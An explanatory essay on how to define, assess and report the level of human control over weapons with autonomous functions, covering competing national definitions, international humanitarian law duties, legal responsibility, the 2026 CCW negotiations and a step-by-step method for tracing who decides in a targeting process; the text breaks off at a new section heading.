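# Measuring and reporting the level of human control over systems with autonomous capabilities

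## What the level of human control is and how it differs from intended use

The level of human control over a system is how far identified people can direct, limit, understand and stop a given function of that system in given conditions. A system's intended use is the task and setting for which people design or field it, such as striking radars or guarding a ship. Knowing one does not tell you the other. For example, a gun that guards a ship may fire without anyone's approval or only after an officer presses a button.

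Weapons with some autonomous functions are already common. In *Autonomous Systems*, a book of essays they edited for NATO in 2015, Williams and Scharre counted at least 30 countries that had fielded or were developing defensive weapons that can engage incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, but progress has been slow, partly because of disputes over terminology. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Enemark complained that delegates often start by discussing why a type of weapon ought to be legal or illegal and end up arguing about what "autonomy" means in general.

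### Systems, platforms and functions

A platform is the part of a military capability that carries out the task, such as an aircraft. The system is the whole capability, including the control station, communications links, software and crew. Andrew Williams, then an analyst at a NATO headquarters, illustrated the difference with the Predator drone. Nobody sits in the aircraft, but an operator and a large ground crew run it, so the platform is unmanned and the system is manned. Systems also nest inside one another, from a flight-control computer up to a country's entire air defence. Anyone who calls a system autonomous therefore has to say where its boundary lies, because a wide enough boundary always includes a person.

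An autonomous function is a task that a system completes without human intervention once someone has activated it. Paul Scharre, Williams's co-editor, gave the example of a self-driving car, which drives itself to a destination that a person chooses. Some fighter jets take over the controls if the pilot becomes disoriented and is about to hit the ground. Such a jet is autonomous in that function but not in most of its others. A machine has many functions, each with its own split of work between person and computer, so "autonomous" has a definite meaning only when it describes a function. Williams compared the phrase "autonomous system" to calling a vehicle "radio-enabled", which might have been informative when radios were new.

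For weapons, the functions that matter most are selecting a target and applying force to it, which diplomats and lawyers call the critical functions. Enemark argued that a drone could take off, navigate and land by itself without raising serious ethical concerns, so long as people kept control of the critical functions.

Engineers often distinguish "automatic" functions, which follow fixed rules with largely predictable results, from "autonomous" ones, which adapt to circumstances. Williams made this distinction himself, then conceded that it is "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much human control is appropriate. That seems mostly right, since a person who cannot stop a machine is in the same position whether it runs on a simple switch or a learning algorithm. The distinction does matter to how well people can understand and predict the machine, which is one part of control, but it has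 little bearing on the other parts.

Three informal phrases describe the relationship between person and machine. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a function, then waits for a person before continuing. With a human "on the loop", the machine continues on its own while a person watches and can step in. With a human "out of the loop", the machine continues on its own and nobody can step in.

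The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful but imprecise. A supervisor is "on the loop" whether they have one second or ten minutes to object to a strike. The phrases also have less official standing than their popularity suggests. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS written before the US military revised its policy in 2023, pointed out that the policy then in force never used the phrase "human in the loop".

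### The call for a standard

The Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), a programme of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union, made an early and clear case for looking at control first. Seven of those nations formally contributed to its project on autonomy, which studied definitions, law, ethics and human factors, military operations, and technology. Kuptel and Williams (2014) set out the resulting guidance for policymakers in *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, cautioning that it did not necessarily reflect any nation's official view.

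They complained that media accounts tended to conflate a system's intended use with the autonomy of some of its functions. This hid what they considered more relevant: the level of human control, especially when a system takes lethal action, and whether that action complies with the law.

Drones show how people can confuse a system's level of human control with its use. By 2015, Williams observed, the word "drone" had come to stand for armed, remotely piloted aircraft and their use in recent wars. Someone who objects to a drone strike because of where it happened or whom it killed is objecting to a use. The strike may still have involved a good deal of human control, if the crew flew the aircraft and released the weapon remotely. A weapon that shoots down missiles attracts far less suspicion because its purpose sounds defensive, yet it may choose its targets without anyone approving each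 shot.

The distinction does not depend on the claim about the media. Kuptel and Williams cited no news stories to support that claim (the project kept its references for a separate volume), so it is a judgement by people who worked in the field rather than a measured finding.

Kuptel and Williams recommended that policymakers focus less on whether a system has autonomous functions and more on the level of human control, accountability and the type of decision people hand over. They also urged governments to "pursue an agreed standard for expressing level of human control", but did not supply one themselves. They wanted a standard because countries in a coalition have different rules about what machines may do within their borders. Each partner needs to know which of an ally's functions are autonomous, which decisions the ally has given to the technology, and how the equipment will interact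 with other people and machines. A partner can't learn this from the word "autonomous" alone.

Williams made the same argument at greater length in his 2015 chapter. (He also co-wrote the guidance, and the chapter grew out of the same project, so the two are not independent sources.) From existing definitions, he drew up a list of seven things an autonomous agent does, including having goals, sensing its surroundings and adapting its own behaviour. He took the list to a workshop of specialists, who could not agree on how best to describe an autonomous system. He attributed this to autonomy being relational, meaning that it can be properly defined only with reference to conditions outside the machine, whereas mass and temperature belong to an object wherever it is.

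So he instead defined "autonomous functioning" as the ability of a system, platform or piece of software to complete a task without human intervention, through behaviour that arises when computer programming interacts with the outside world. Design trade-offs, mission complexity, the operating environment, and law or policy determine which functions are autonomous and how far operators (the people who run or supervise the system) can direct, control or cancel them.

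Williams meant his definition to exclude fixed-rule functions, and he thought most defence systems then labelled autonomous would be better described as automatic. Read strictly, the definition leaves out much of the equipment that people argue about. When assessing control, it is safer to treat any task as autonomous if the system completes it without intervention, whether or not its software adapts.

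Williams wanted policymakers to look at "the level of human control necessary and possible over a machine". How much control is necessary and how much is possible are separate questions, and intended use affects each differently.

### One use, two levels of control, and the reverse

Two weapons can have the same intended use but different levels of human control. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches a large area for enemy radar signals and crashes into the source when it detects one, without needing a link to an operator. A second munition could hunt the same radars but report each one to an operator and wait for approval, which would give people much more control over target selection.

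Systems with the same level of human control can carry very different risks. Scharre gave the example of a mine and a toaster, which both work by a simple mechanical switch and leave the human out of the loop after activation. The comparison is inexact because a toaster usually has a cancel button. A closer match would be a supervised gun aimed first at incoming missiles and then at people, with the same override switch and the same few seconds in which to use it. The level of control could be identical in both uses, but hardly anyone would find them equally acceptable.

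Before 2023, US Department of Defense policy allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets when defending manned bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select humans as targets. This exception limited how the weapons could be used, even though the supervisor could have the same powers over them in both cases.

A system's intended use affects how much control people need over it, but an assessor cannot tell from the use how much control they have. Kuptel and Williams said that the necessary level depends on the situation, the applicable law and the tolerable risk, and that policymakers should consider what kind of decision the machine takes over, where it will operate and what would happen if it decided wrongly. Part of the requirement comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how armed conflict is fought.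 Enemark likewise thought that some contexts require tight restrictions on the machine, while milder forms of control would be enough in others.

The Harpy is his example of how the setting can make a reasonable-sounding design fail. It attacks only radars and cannot fly beyond set boundaries or for longer than a set time. But people may unexpectedly come close to the radar after launch. The Harpy is apparently not designed to deactivate itself when they do, and an operator cannot always deactivate it remotely. This might matter little in an empty desert but could be decisive next to a busy road, even though the operator has the same powers in both places.

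The setting also affects what people can do. Jamming can cut the link to an operator, and a large salvo of missiles can leave too little time for a person to judge each one. The level of control therefore has to refer to specified conditions. An assessor has to establish how much control identified people have over a function in those conditions, and how much they ought to have, given the weapon's purpose. Describing the weapon as "defensive" helps to answer the second question but does not show whether anyone can stop it.

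### Competing definitions of an autonomous weapon

The label "autonomous weapon" does not convey the level of human control, because governments have never agreed on what it covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a debate in which still no one agrees on its meaning.

Under the US definition, as reported by DefenseScoop (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can perform the critical functions of choosing and attacking targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared this text with the 2012 version and found only one change to the definition, the deletion of "human" before "operator".

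The older UK definition was far stricter. It required a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight, although oversight might still be present. No existing machine clearly met that description when the Ministry of Defence adopted it. The Harpy fits the US definition and falls well short of the UK one, yet the people who launch it have the same control over it under either definition.

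Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, examined twelve official definitions and were highly critical of the British one. They accepted that a definition aimed at future machines might help regulators act before the technology is developed. But they worried that a government could truthfully promise never to build "autonomous weapons" under that definition while giving its weapons more and more autonomy. By 2022 the UK had also adopted NATO's definition, without withdrawing its own. Enemark urged the government to move closer to the American wording.

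The broader US definition has its own limitation as a guide to control, because it covers both a closely supervised missile defence and a munition that nobody can recall. The Department of Defense addresses control in a separate rule. These weapons must be designed to let commanders, who authorise their use, and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

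Some other definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the level of human control. China's 2018 definition covers only weapons that nobody can terminate once started, and France's 2016 definition requires a total absence of human supervision. Anyone using either definition would have to establish the level of control before knowing whether a weapon counted as autonomous.

Taddeo and Blanchard tried to write a definition that favours no policy. They identified four factors: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose of use. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal state to reach a goal in a changing environment without direct intervention by another agent. The internal state is the program's configuration at a given moment, such as the weights in a neural network. The weapon is deployed to exert physical force and can identify,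 select or attack a target unaided. It may also be able to change some of its operating rules. Once deployed, it can operate with a human in, on or out of the loop.

Purpose is thus part of what makes something an autonomous weapon, while control can vary from one deployment to the next. The paper first lists human control among the essential factors in the definition, but later calls it a mode of deployment that does not define the weapon. The later position fits the paper's wording better and supports recording control and purpose separately.

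Their definition is also very broad in one respect, since "identify, select or attack" would seem to include a weapon that only identifies targets by itself and leaves the rest to a person. But it is narrow in excluding landmines because they merely react to a trigger. The 2012 US policy also excluded mines. Yet once soldiers have laid an ordinary mine and left, they cannot choose who sets it off or stop it from exploding.

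## What the law of armed conflict requires people to be able to decide

International humanitarian law (IHL) places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, but it has no general rule on how much control people must keep over a weapon. They can perform those duties only if they know certain facts, can foresee certain effects and can still change their decisions at certain points. An assessor can therefore work out from each duty what control it requires.

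Most of these duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some important military powers, including the United States and Israel, never joined it. They still accept the basic rules on attacks as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined, though they dispute some details. The treaty defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The same rules therefore apply to a weapon that only protects a base and to one that searches for targets behind enemy lines.

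### Three rules on attacks

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature. A school might qualify while soldiers are firing from it, but would normally stop qualifying once they left. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight also stops being a lawful target.

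To respect this rule, someone has to know what the weapon will react to. With many guided missiles, a person picks out the object to hit. With an autonomous weapon, the user instead chooses a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote IHL. After someone activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match the profile. So the user needs to know what the profile covers and what else in the area might match it, such as a tractor that resembles an armoured vehicle to an infrared sensor.

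IHL also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. In an updated version of its paper from March 2026, the ICRC gave the example of machine learning that lets a weapon's functioning change after activation. If this stops the user from understanding or predicting what the weapon will do, the ICRC thinks the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature.

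The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. A commander firing a single missile at a known building can make one estimate of who is likely to be inside or nearby, but a commander using a weapon that searches an area for hours has to consider a range of possible strikes.

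Software can help estimate harm, for example by counting the buildings within range of a blast. It is less useful for deciding whether that harm is excessive, because that depends on the expected military advantage, which in turn depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a radar just before an air raid could bring a large advantage, but very little if headquarters cancels the raid. A munition already in the air would not have information about the cancellation.

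The rule on precautions in attack governs what people do before and during an attack. They must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit. They must also call off or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. "Feasible" generally means practically possible, given the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time.

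The duty to cancel an attack has the most obvious connection with control, but a weapon is not illegal just because it lacks an abort button. Armies lawfully fire shells and rockets that nobody can recall. But the duty depends on a problem "becoming apparent", which cannot happen if people have arranged not to look. If a commander could practicably have used a weapon with a video link and chose one without it, the duties of constant care and of choosing less harmful means would make that choice hard to defend. The choice becomes harder to defend as the gap between the last human check and the strike grows.

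These duties suggest the following questions, which an assessor can answer from mission plans, test results and interviews with the people involved.

| Duty | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|
| Distinction at launch | Who knows what the target profile covers, and how did they check which civilian objects or protected people in the area might match it? |
| Distinction after launch | How long after the last human check could the weapon strike, and could the target's status change in that time? |
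| Proportionality | What kinds of strike do the chosen settings allow, and who compared the expected civilian harm from each kind with the expected advantage? |
| Precautions at launch | Could the commander practicably have chosen a weapon, setting, place or time that would put fewer civilians at risk? |
| Precautions after launch | If civilians appeared near the target, who would notice, and could that person stop the strike in time? |

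### Why a lawful target is not enough

Suppose a commander sends a munition to search for radars in an area where every radar belongs to the enemy's armed forces. One stands in an empty field and another next to a block of flats. Both are clearly military objectives, but the expected harm from hitting the radar by the flats might be excessive in the evening and acceptable once the residents have left. The commander does not know which radar the munition will find first, or when.

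The munition also reacts to a signal rather than to the radar itself, so an enemy could draw it to a residential street by putting a decoy transmitter there. The ICRC lists such deception, along with hacking and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Objects that are military only because of how people use them are harder to identify as targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to purely civilian service before the weapon strikes. A description of the bus's shape and heat would fit equally well at both times. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It also wants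 a complete ban on using autonomous weapons to target people, because it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which this would not create a significant risk of violations, partly because a machine would have to recognise that someone was wounded or surrendering.

Militaries already observe some of these limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. An operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception. Where a weapon is used and whether it is supervised matter as much as the choice of target. If a buyer uses a weapon over a town without supervision, the conditions that made earlier use acceptable no longer hold, even if the manufacturer defends it as attacking only radars. A statement of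 intended use such as "anti-radar" helps answer the distinction questions in the table but hardly helps with the others.

### Whether the law requires human control

Governments broadly agree that people must follow international humanitarian law (IHL) when they use autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether IHL therefore requires human control, and about what people would have to control.

The ICRC argues that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons. States and armed groups are abstractions, so only human beings can carry out their legal duties, and the treaty addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software can handle technical tasks, but a person has to determine whether the attack is lawful. Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of a strike, the ICRC concludes that the user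 must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. That judgment must cover the whole area and period in which the weapon is active and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody could make it for a weapon that roams for days among many kinds of object. A user can make it only if people restrict the weapon and its surroundings so tightly that few outcomes are possible.

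This may seem to ask more of these users than the law asks of others, such as an artillery commander, who cannot foresee where each shell will land. Singapore's delegate made a related point at the CCW talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript. The delegate said the legal standard is forward-looking from the time of the decision and does not require perfect prediction.

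The ICRC concedes much of this with its phrase "reasonably foreseeable". But the artillery commander chooses a target and is unsure how close to it the shells will fall, whereas the user of a searching munition is unsure which object it will attack, and so may not know which civilians it could endanger. That seems a good reason to expect the user to check the area more thoroughly beforehand.

Some of the ICRC's recommendations go beyond existing law. It wants a new treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and require effective supervision and timely intervention for all others. In August 2026, it described its proposed prohibitions and restrictions as "additional and complementary to existing IHL". An assessor who finds that a weapon does not meet them has not necessarily found a breach of existing law.

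The legal panel of the multinational MCDC project took a more permissive view in 2014, holding that existing law lets militaries delegate functions to a machine as long as people can use the system lawfully. No treaty rule requires a human to select targets, which supports the panel's view. But few weapons would fail this test, because almost all can be used lawfully in some circumstances. A state considers whether lawful use is possible in a weapon review, the legal examination of a new weapon. The commander still has to decide whether the particular attack is lawful.

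Israel's delegation went further in the September 2026 talks. It wanted the text to focus on whether the use of a weapon complies with IHL rather than on how people reach their decisions, and it denied that IHL requires a human determination for each use. Judging compliance by outcomes works fairly well for distinction but badly for precautions, because the rule on precautions is largely about what people do. A commander who skips a feasible check has failed to take a required precaution even if, by luck, no civilian is hurt.

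The United States prefers to talk about judgement, and its policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 working paper for the CCW talks, it explained why it distinguishes judgement from control. An operator who can control every aspect of a weapon but approves its recommended strikes by reflex is exercising little or no judgement over the use of force. Conversely, a ship's captain might think hard about the risk to airliners before switching on an automatic gun, then have almost no influence over individual shots.

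The American example shows that control without judgement is inadequate, which is a serious objection to counting approval buttons as proof of control. It doesn't show that judgement is enough, since a captain who correctly decides that an approaching aircraft is civilian has achieved nothing if the gun fires anyway.

By September 2026 the two camps had moved closer together. According to Pakistan's delegate in the United Nations transcript, the United States had proposed that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed the idea but asked what "giving effect" would involve. The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If "giving effect" meant only that personnel act with care, a diligent commander would meet the requirement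 no matter what the machine could do.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about when people must be able to act on their judgement. Ireland proposed that they should remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway read the proposal as requiring only that, when the law calls for a judgement, people can apply the result to the system at that point. In Norway's view, a decision before activation will sometimes be enough, but the duty of constant care can require people to reassess when circumstances change.

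Norway's reading is persuasive because it ties the ability to intervene to the duties that intervention would serve. It is also compatible with what the ICRC's delegate told the same meeting, which was that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. This would explain why a missile that nobody can recall may be lawful to use against a warship far from other vessels, while a gun with an attentive supervisor may be unlawful to use if the supervisor can't tell what it is shooting at.

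An assessor should look for judgement and control separately. Someone must have had the information and time to make each judgement the law required, and someone, often a different person, must have had a way to make the weapon conform to that judgement.

### Who is responsible for unlawful harm

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, generally without proof that any individual intended a violation. The state is still responsible if a machine chose the target, because its own personnel put the machine to work. But there must be a violation, and the rules on proportionality and precautions depend on what people expected and what was feasible. If a well-tested weapon hits a house because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, the state may not have broken those rules. The case against it would be much stronger if engineers had reported the fault and a commander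 had launched the weapon over a village anyway.

Criminal liability is harder to establish because it depends on a person's state of mind. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court by default requires a person to act with intent and knowledge. They must have intended the consequences of their act or known that these would follow in the ordinary course of events. In the Lubanga case in 2014, the court's appeals judges held that such foresight requires virtual certainty. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had accepted a lower standard, recklessness, for the crime of attacking civilians.

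The difference could decide a case involving an autonomous weapon. An operator might know that a munition sometimes mistakes buses for military trucks and still launch it near a bus route, hoping it will not hit a bus. A court that accepts recklessness might convict the operator, but one that requires near certainty probably would not, unless the mistakes were so frequent that a strike on a bus was practically inevitable.

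Each part of control affects this differently. How well the operator understood the system affects what they knew. Whether they could have stopped the strike affects whether a court can blame them for letting it continue. The American operator who approves everything by reflex is a hard case because their name is on the decision, yet they may have had no idea the target was civilian. Recording that "a human approved the strike" would make this person look more culpable than they may be and draw attention away from whoever gave them two seconds to decide.

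Broadly, command responsibility makes superiors liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or had reason to know about it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. A weapon is not a subordinate, since it cannot commit a crime or face punishment. If a munition kills civilians and no person has committed a crime, the doctrine normally does not apply. Commanders can still be directly liable for their own orders, such as an order to deploy a weapon they know to be indiscriminate. That liability can depend on which test reports reached the commander, who set the weapon's limits, and whether the commander had the power to withdraw it after earlier mistakes.

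Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign group delivered at the CCW talks in March, claims that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. That is too strong for states, which can be responsible for using a weapon precisely because they failed to control it. It is more convincing for individuals, because if responsibility for design, settings and launch is divided among enough people, each of them may have acted reasonably by the standards of criminal law even though the result was terrible.

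### The CCW text and the 2026 Review Conference

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under the CCW tried to agree on what a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons might contain. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The December 2025 version used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). By July 2026, the draft report used "human judgement and control" and listed measures to implement them.

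At the last session, which began on 31 August, the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the old wording could lead people to think it required ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. The United Kingdom also approved, saying that states control their forces through many mechanisms, only some of which are human. Pakistan disliked the new order, warning that the text could suggest a machine might control itself if "human" applied only to "judgment".

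The chair's proposal also said that people exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine", from the anticipated effects, that the weapon's use will comply with the law. Pakistan saw a possible loophole, because a state could make that determination in good faith and claim to have met the whole requirement, even if it had no way to constrain what the weapon did next.

Delegates also disagreed about the accompanying measures, such as limits on types of target and on the area and duration of an operation. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary for any autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. Canada and Israel regarded them as tools that states could choose according to the circumstances. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. An assessor can therefore use such a list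 to organise an inquiry, but cannot treat a missing item as proof of illegality.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another unofficial transcript, shows that In den Bosch presented the report to states the following week. The report kept the reversed phrase. It required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and explained how people exercise them. It also required that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

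Shortly before the adoption, the chair had recorded an understanding about which weapons the text covers. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he explained that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered proposals based on its design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A government therefore could not exclude a weapon from the description simply by calling it defensive. He also distinguished between a particular formation of vehicles that personnel have picked out themselves and a category of vehicles within which the system chooses. Only the choice within a category counts as target selection by the system.

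The report is not law. Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control. Austria regretted last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, but still considered the result a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch gave much the same assessment in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). By then, more than 70 states had backed the group's work as a basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

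The Review Conference in November, where the treaty's parties decide on its future, did not give those states the mandate they wanted. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, was more positive in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), saying that states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years.

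States have not yet agreed whether that instrument will be binding, or how much a person must be able to do after activating a weapon. The CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any one of them can block an agreement.

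## Deciding which functions, decisions and people to assess

The law expects particular people to make judgements at particular moments and to be able to act on them. Before measuring whether they can, an assessor has to decide which parts of an operation to examine. This choice can determine the result in advance, because an assessment that covers enough of the operation will always include a person.

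Suppose a country buys a loitering munition that spends up to an hour searching 100 square kilometres for air-defence radars. It carries one warhead. When it detects a signal that matches its target profile, it shows the operator an image and attacks 15 seconds later unless the operator stops it. The operator cannot steer it or choose its target.

These figures are invented, but real weapons have comparable ones. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, reports that a sample of loitering munitions for use against people had flight times of 15 minutes to six hours and ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

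### From a boundary to a list of people

The assessor can work in five steps:

1. Draw the boundary of the system and write down the hardware, software, communications links and people inside it.
2. List the functions that these people and machines perform.
3. Mark the critical functions (selecting a target and applying force), along with any others that largely determine how those turn out.
4. For each function, name everyone who can affect it, what they can do, and until when.
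5. Repeat this for each phase of the mission, because people gain and lose powers as it goes on.

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) offer a useful template for the list of functions. They argue that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon in the way that chemical weapons are, because developers can add autonomous capabilities to almost anything. They propose that developers keep a database with an entry for each capability, covering its intended uses, programming techniques, known risks, internal components (such as sensors and code) and external components (such as networks and user inputs). Each entry would also list what people should watch for at each stage, from design and purchase through testing and training to deployment.

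The template is only a proposal, but it addresses a real problem, since an error in one component can cause trouble in another. If the munition's navigation drifts by two kilometres, its radar detector may work perfectly and still lead it to a target outside the area the commander approved. Navigation is not a critical function, but it belongs on the list because a limit on the search area has little effect without accurate navigation.

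In the fourth step, the assessor should record what each person can actually do. Someone who has an abort button but needs a superior's permission to press it may not be able to stop an attack in 15 seconds. An engineer may have written the matching software but have no say in when or where anyone uses it.

### How the boundary changes the answer

Who controls target selection in the invented munition depends on where the assessor draws the system boundary, even though the weapon stays the same. If the boundary encloses only the munition, nobody does. If it also includes the operator and the control station, one person has 15 seconds to reject a selection but cannot make one. Widening it to the whole unit adds the commander, who chose the area and the hour, and the intelligence staff, who advised on which radars were there. Extending it to the manufacturer adds the engineers who helped decide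 which signals count as a match.

There is a good argument for assessing a wide range of people and decisions. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) compare military AI to an aircraft, which cannot operate without its designers, manufacturers, regulators, maintainers and pilots, and count all of these people as part of the system. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* imagines an autonomous weapon killing six noncombatants, after which the public asks only whether the operator had meaningful control. Asking only about the operator leaves out the developers and the campaign planner who brought the weapon into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places.

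But a boundary that wide would let an official truthfully say that "people control target selection" because an engineer helped write the profile three years ago. The best solution is probably to draw the boundary widely when looking for people, then report each person's powers separately, including when they end. The report would then list the engineer as someone who shaped selection three years before launch, and no reader would mistake this for control over today's strike.

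### Where people decide in NATO's targeting process

Much of what an assessor needs to find happens before anyone launches a weapon. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine and legal researcher, described NATO's procedure in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's book. The alliance's political council first sets goals and approves broad sets of targets, such as enemy ground forces or military supplies. The military then works through six phases, which often overlap:

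1. Staff turn the commander's goals into concrete tasks and desired effects.
2. They develop possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets.
3. They work out which weapons or other means could achieve the effect, and what harm to civilians each might cause.
4. The commander matches means to targets and assigns them to units, along with any restrictions.
5. The unit plans the mission in more detail and carries it out.
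6. Staff assess the results and adjust the goals and tasks.

Roorda argued that the process leads up to one central decision, made at the last moment when people can influence the direct violent effects. This isn't always when someone pulls a trigger. For a cruise missile that people can reprogramme in flight, it comes when reprogramming stops being feasible, while for a machine that hunts for tanks by itself, it comes at launch.

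Whoever decides to use the weapon needs to know the current situation, how the weapon will behave, what might change before it strikes, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and their orders require. If they know this, Roorda thought, the weapon doesn't need to tell soldiers from civilians, because people can choose to use it only where its limited abilities are good enough.

For the invented munition with a working link, the central decision comes when the 15 seconds run out. The operator, who has the last chance to stop the attack, makes this decision with an image and whatever they remember from a briefing. The commander may have known much more about the intelligence and the purpose of the strike, but made their decision up to an hour earlier.

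The munition also takes over some of the checking in the second phase. Roorda distinguished specific targets that staff have already checked, such as a particular vehicle at a known location, from sets of targets, such as all enemy vehicles of a certain type. When forces come across a member of a set, they are supposed to collect more information and obtain approval before attacking it, a process NATO calls dynamic targeting. The munition collects the information itself and gives a person 15 seconds to object. An assessor who finds that a lawyer approved "air-defence radars" as a target set still has to find out who checked the individual radar.

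### Control spread over many people

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, took the argument further after talking to more than 50 military practitioners and observing exercises. She argued that target selection happens largely in the second phase, often before anyone has thought about which weapon to use. Debates about the weapon alone leave out this process, in which staff review possible targets several times and then present them to a board that typically includes legal and political advisers. The commander approves, rejects or suspends each target.

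*Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof's post on the ICRC's blog, gives the example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. The pilot has the coordinates and an estimate of civilian harm, but will probably never see the target. A computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law. Ekelhof concluded that the pilot shares control with the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and choose weapons.

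CNA (2018), an American research organisation, concluded from recent battlefield experience that focusing narrowly on the trigger pull would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended safeguards in targeting, policy and testing as well.

If everyone controls a little of the process, there is a risk that nobody judges the attack itself. The British campaign group Article 36 has long argued for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit it with putting human control at the centre of the debate. The group also argues that someone who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without real awareness, is not exercising control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof's pilot seems to be in much the same position.

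Staff at headquarters, rather than the pilot, judged the attack on this particular compound. They examined the building, estimated the harm from bombing it and approved it by name as a target. The arrangement has a weakness, since civilians might enter the compound after the approval and the pilot would not see them.

With the invented munition, there may be no such judgement. Suppose an analyst confirms that all the radars in the area are military, a lawyer approves the area because the map shows farmland, and the commander relies on both. The operator sees a radar in the image, assumes that others have considered the surroundings, and lets the attack go ahead. The radar is next to an occupied farmhouse, and although each person has done something sensible, nobody has compared the value of destroying the radar with the danger to the family inside.

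Distributed control may still be adequate, but the objection is right that involving many people doesn't guarantee enough control. The assessor should trace one plausible attack through the process and establish who knew which object the weapon would hit, who considered the civilians near it, and how that information reached someone who could still stop the attack. If nobody considered that particular attack, the assessor should report this, even if many people approved parts of it. Bode similarly recommends specifying what human control is supposed to achieve and linking each goal to specific people.

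### Whether to assess command instead

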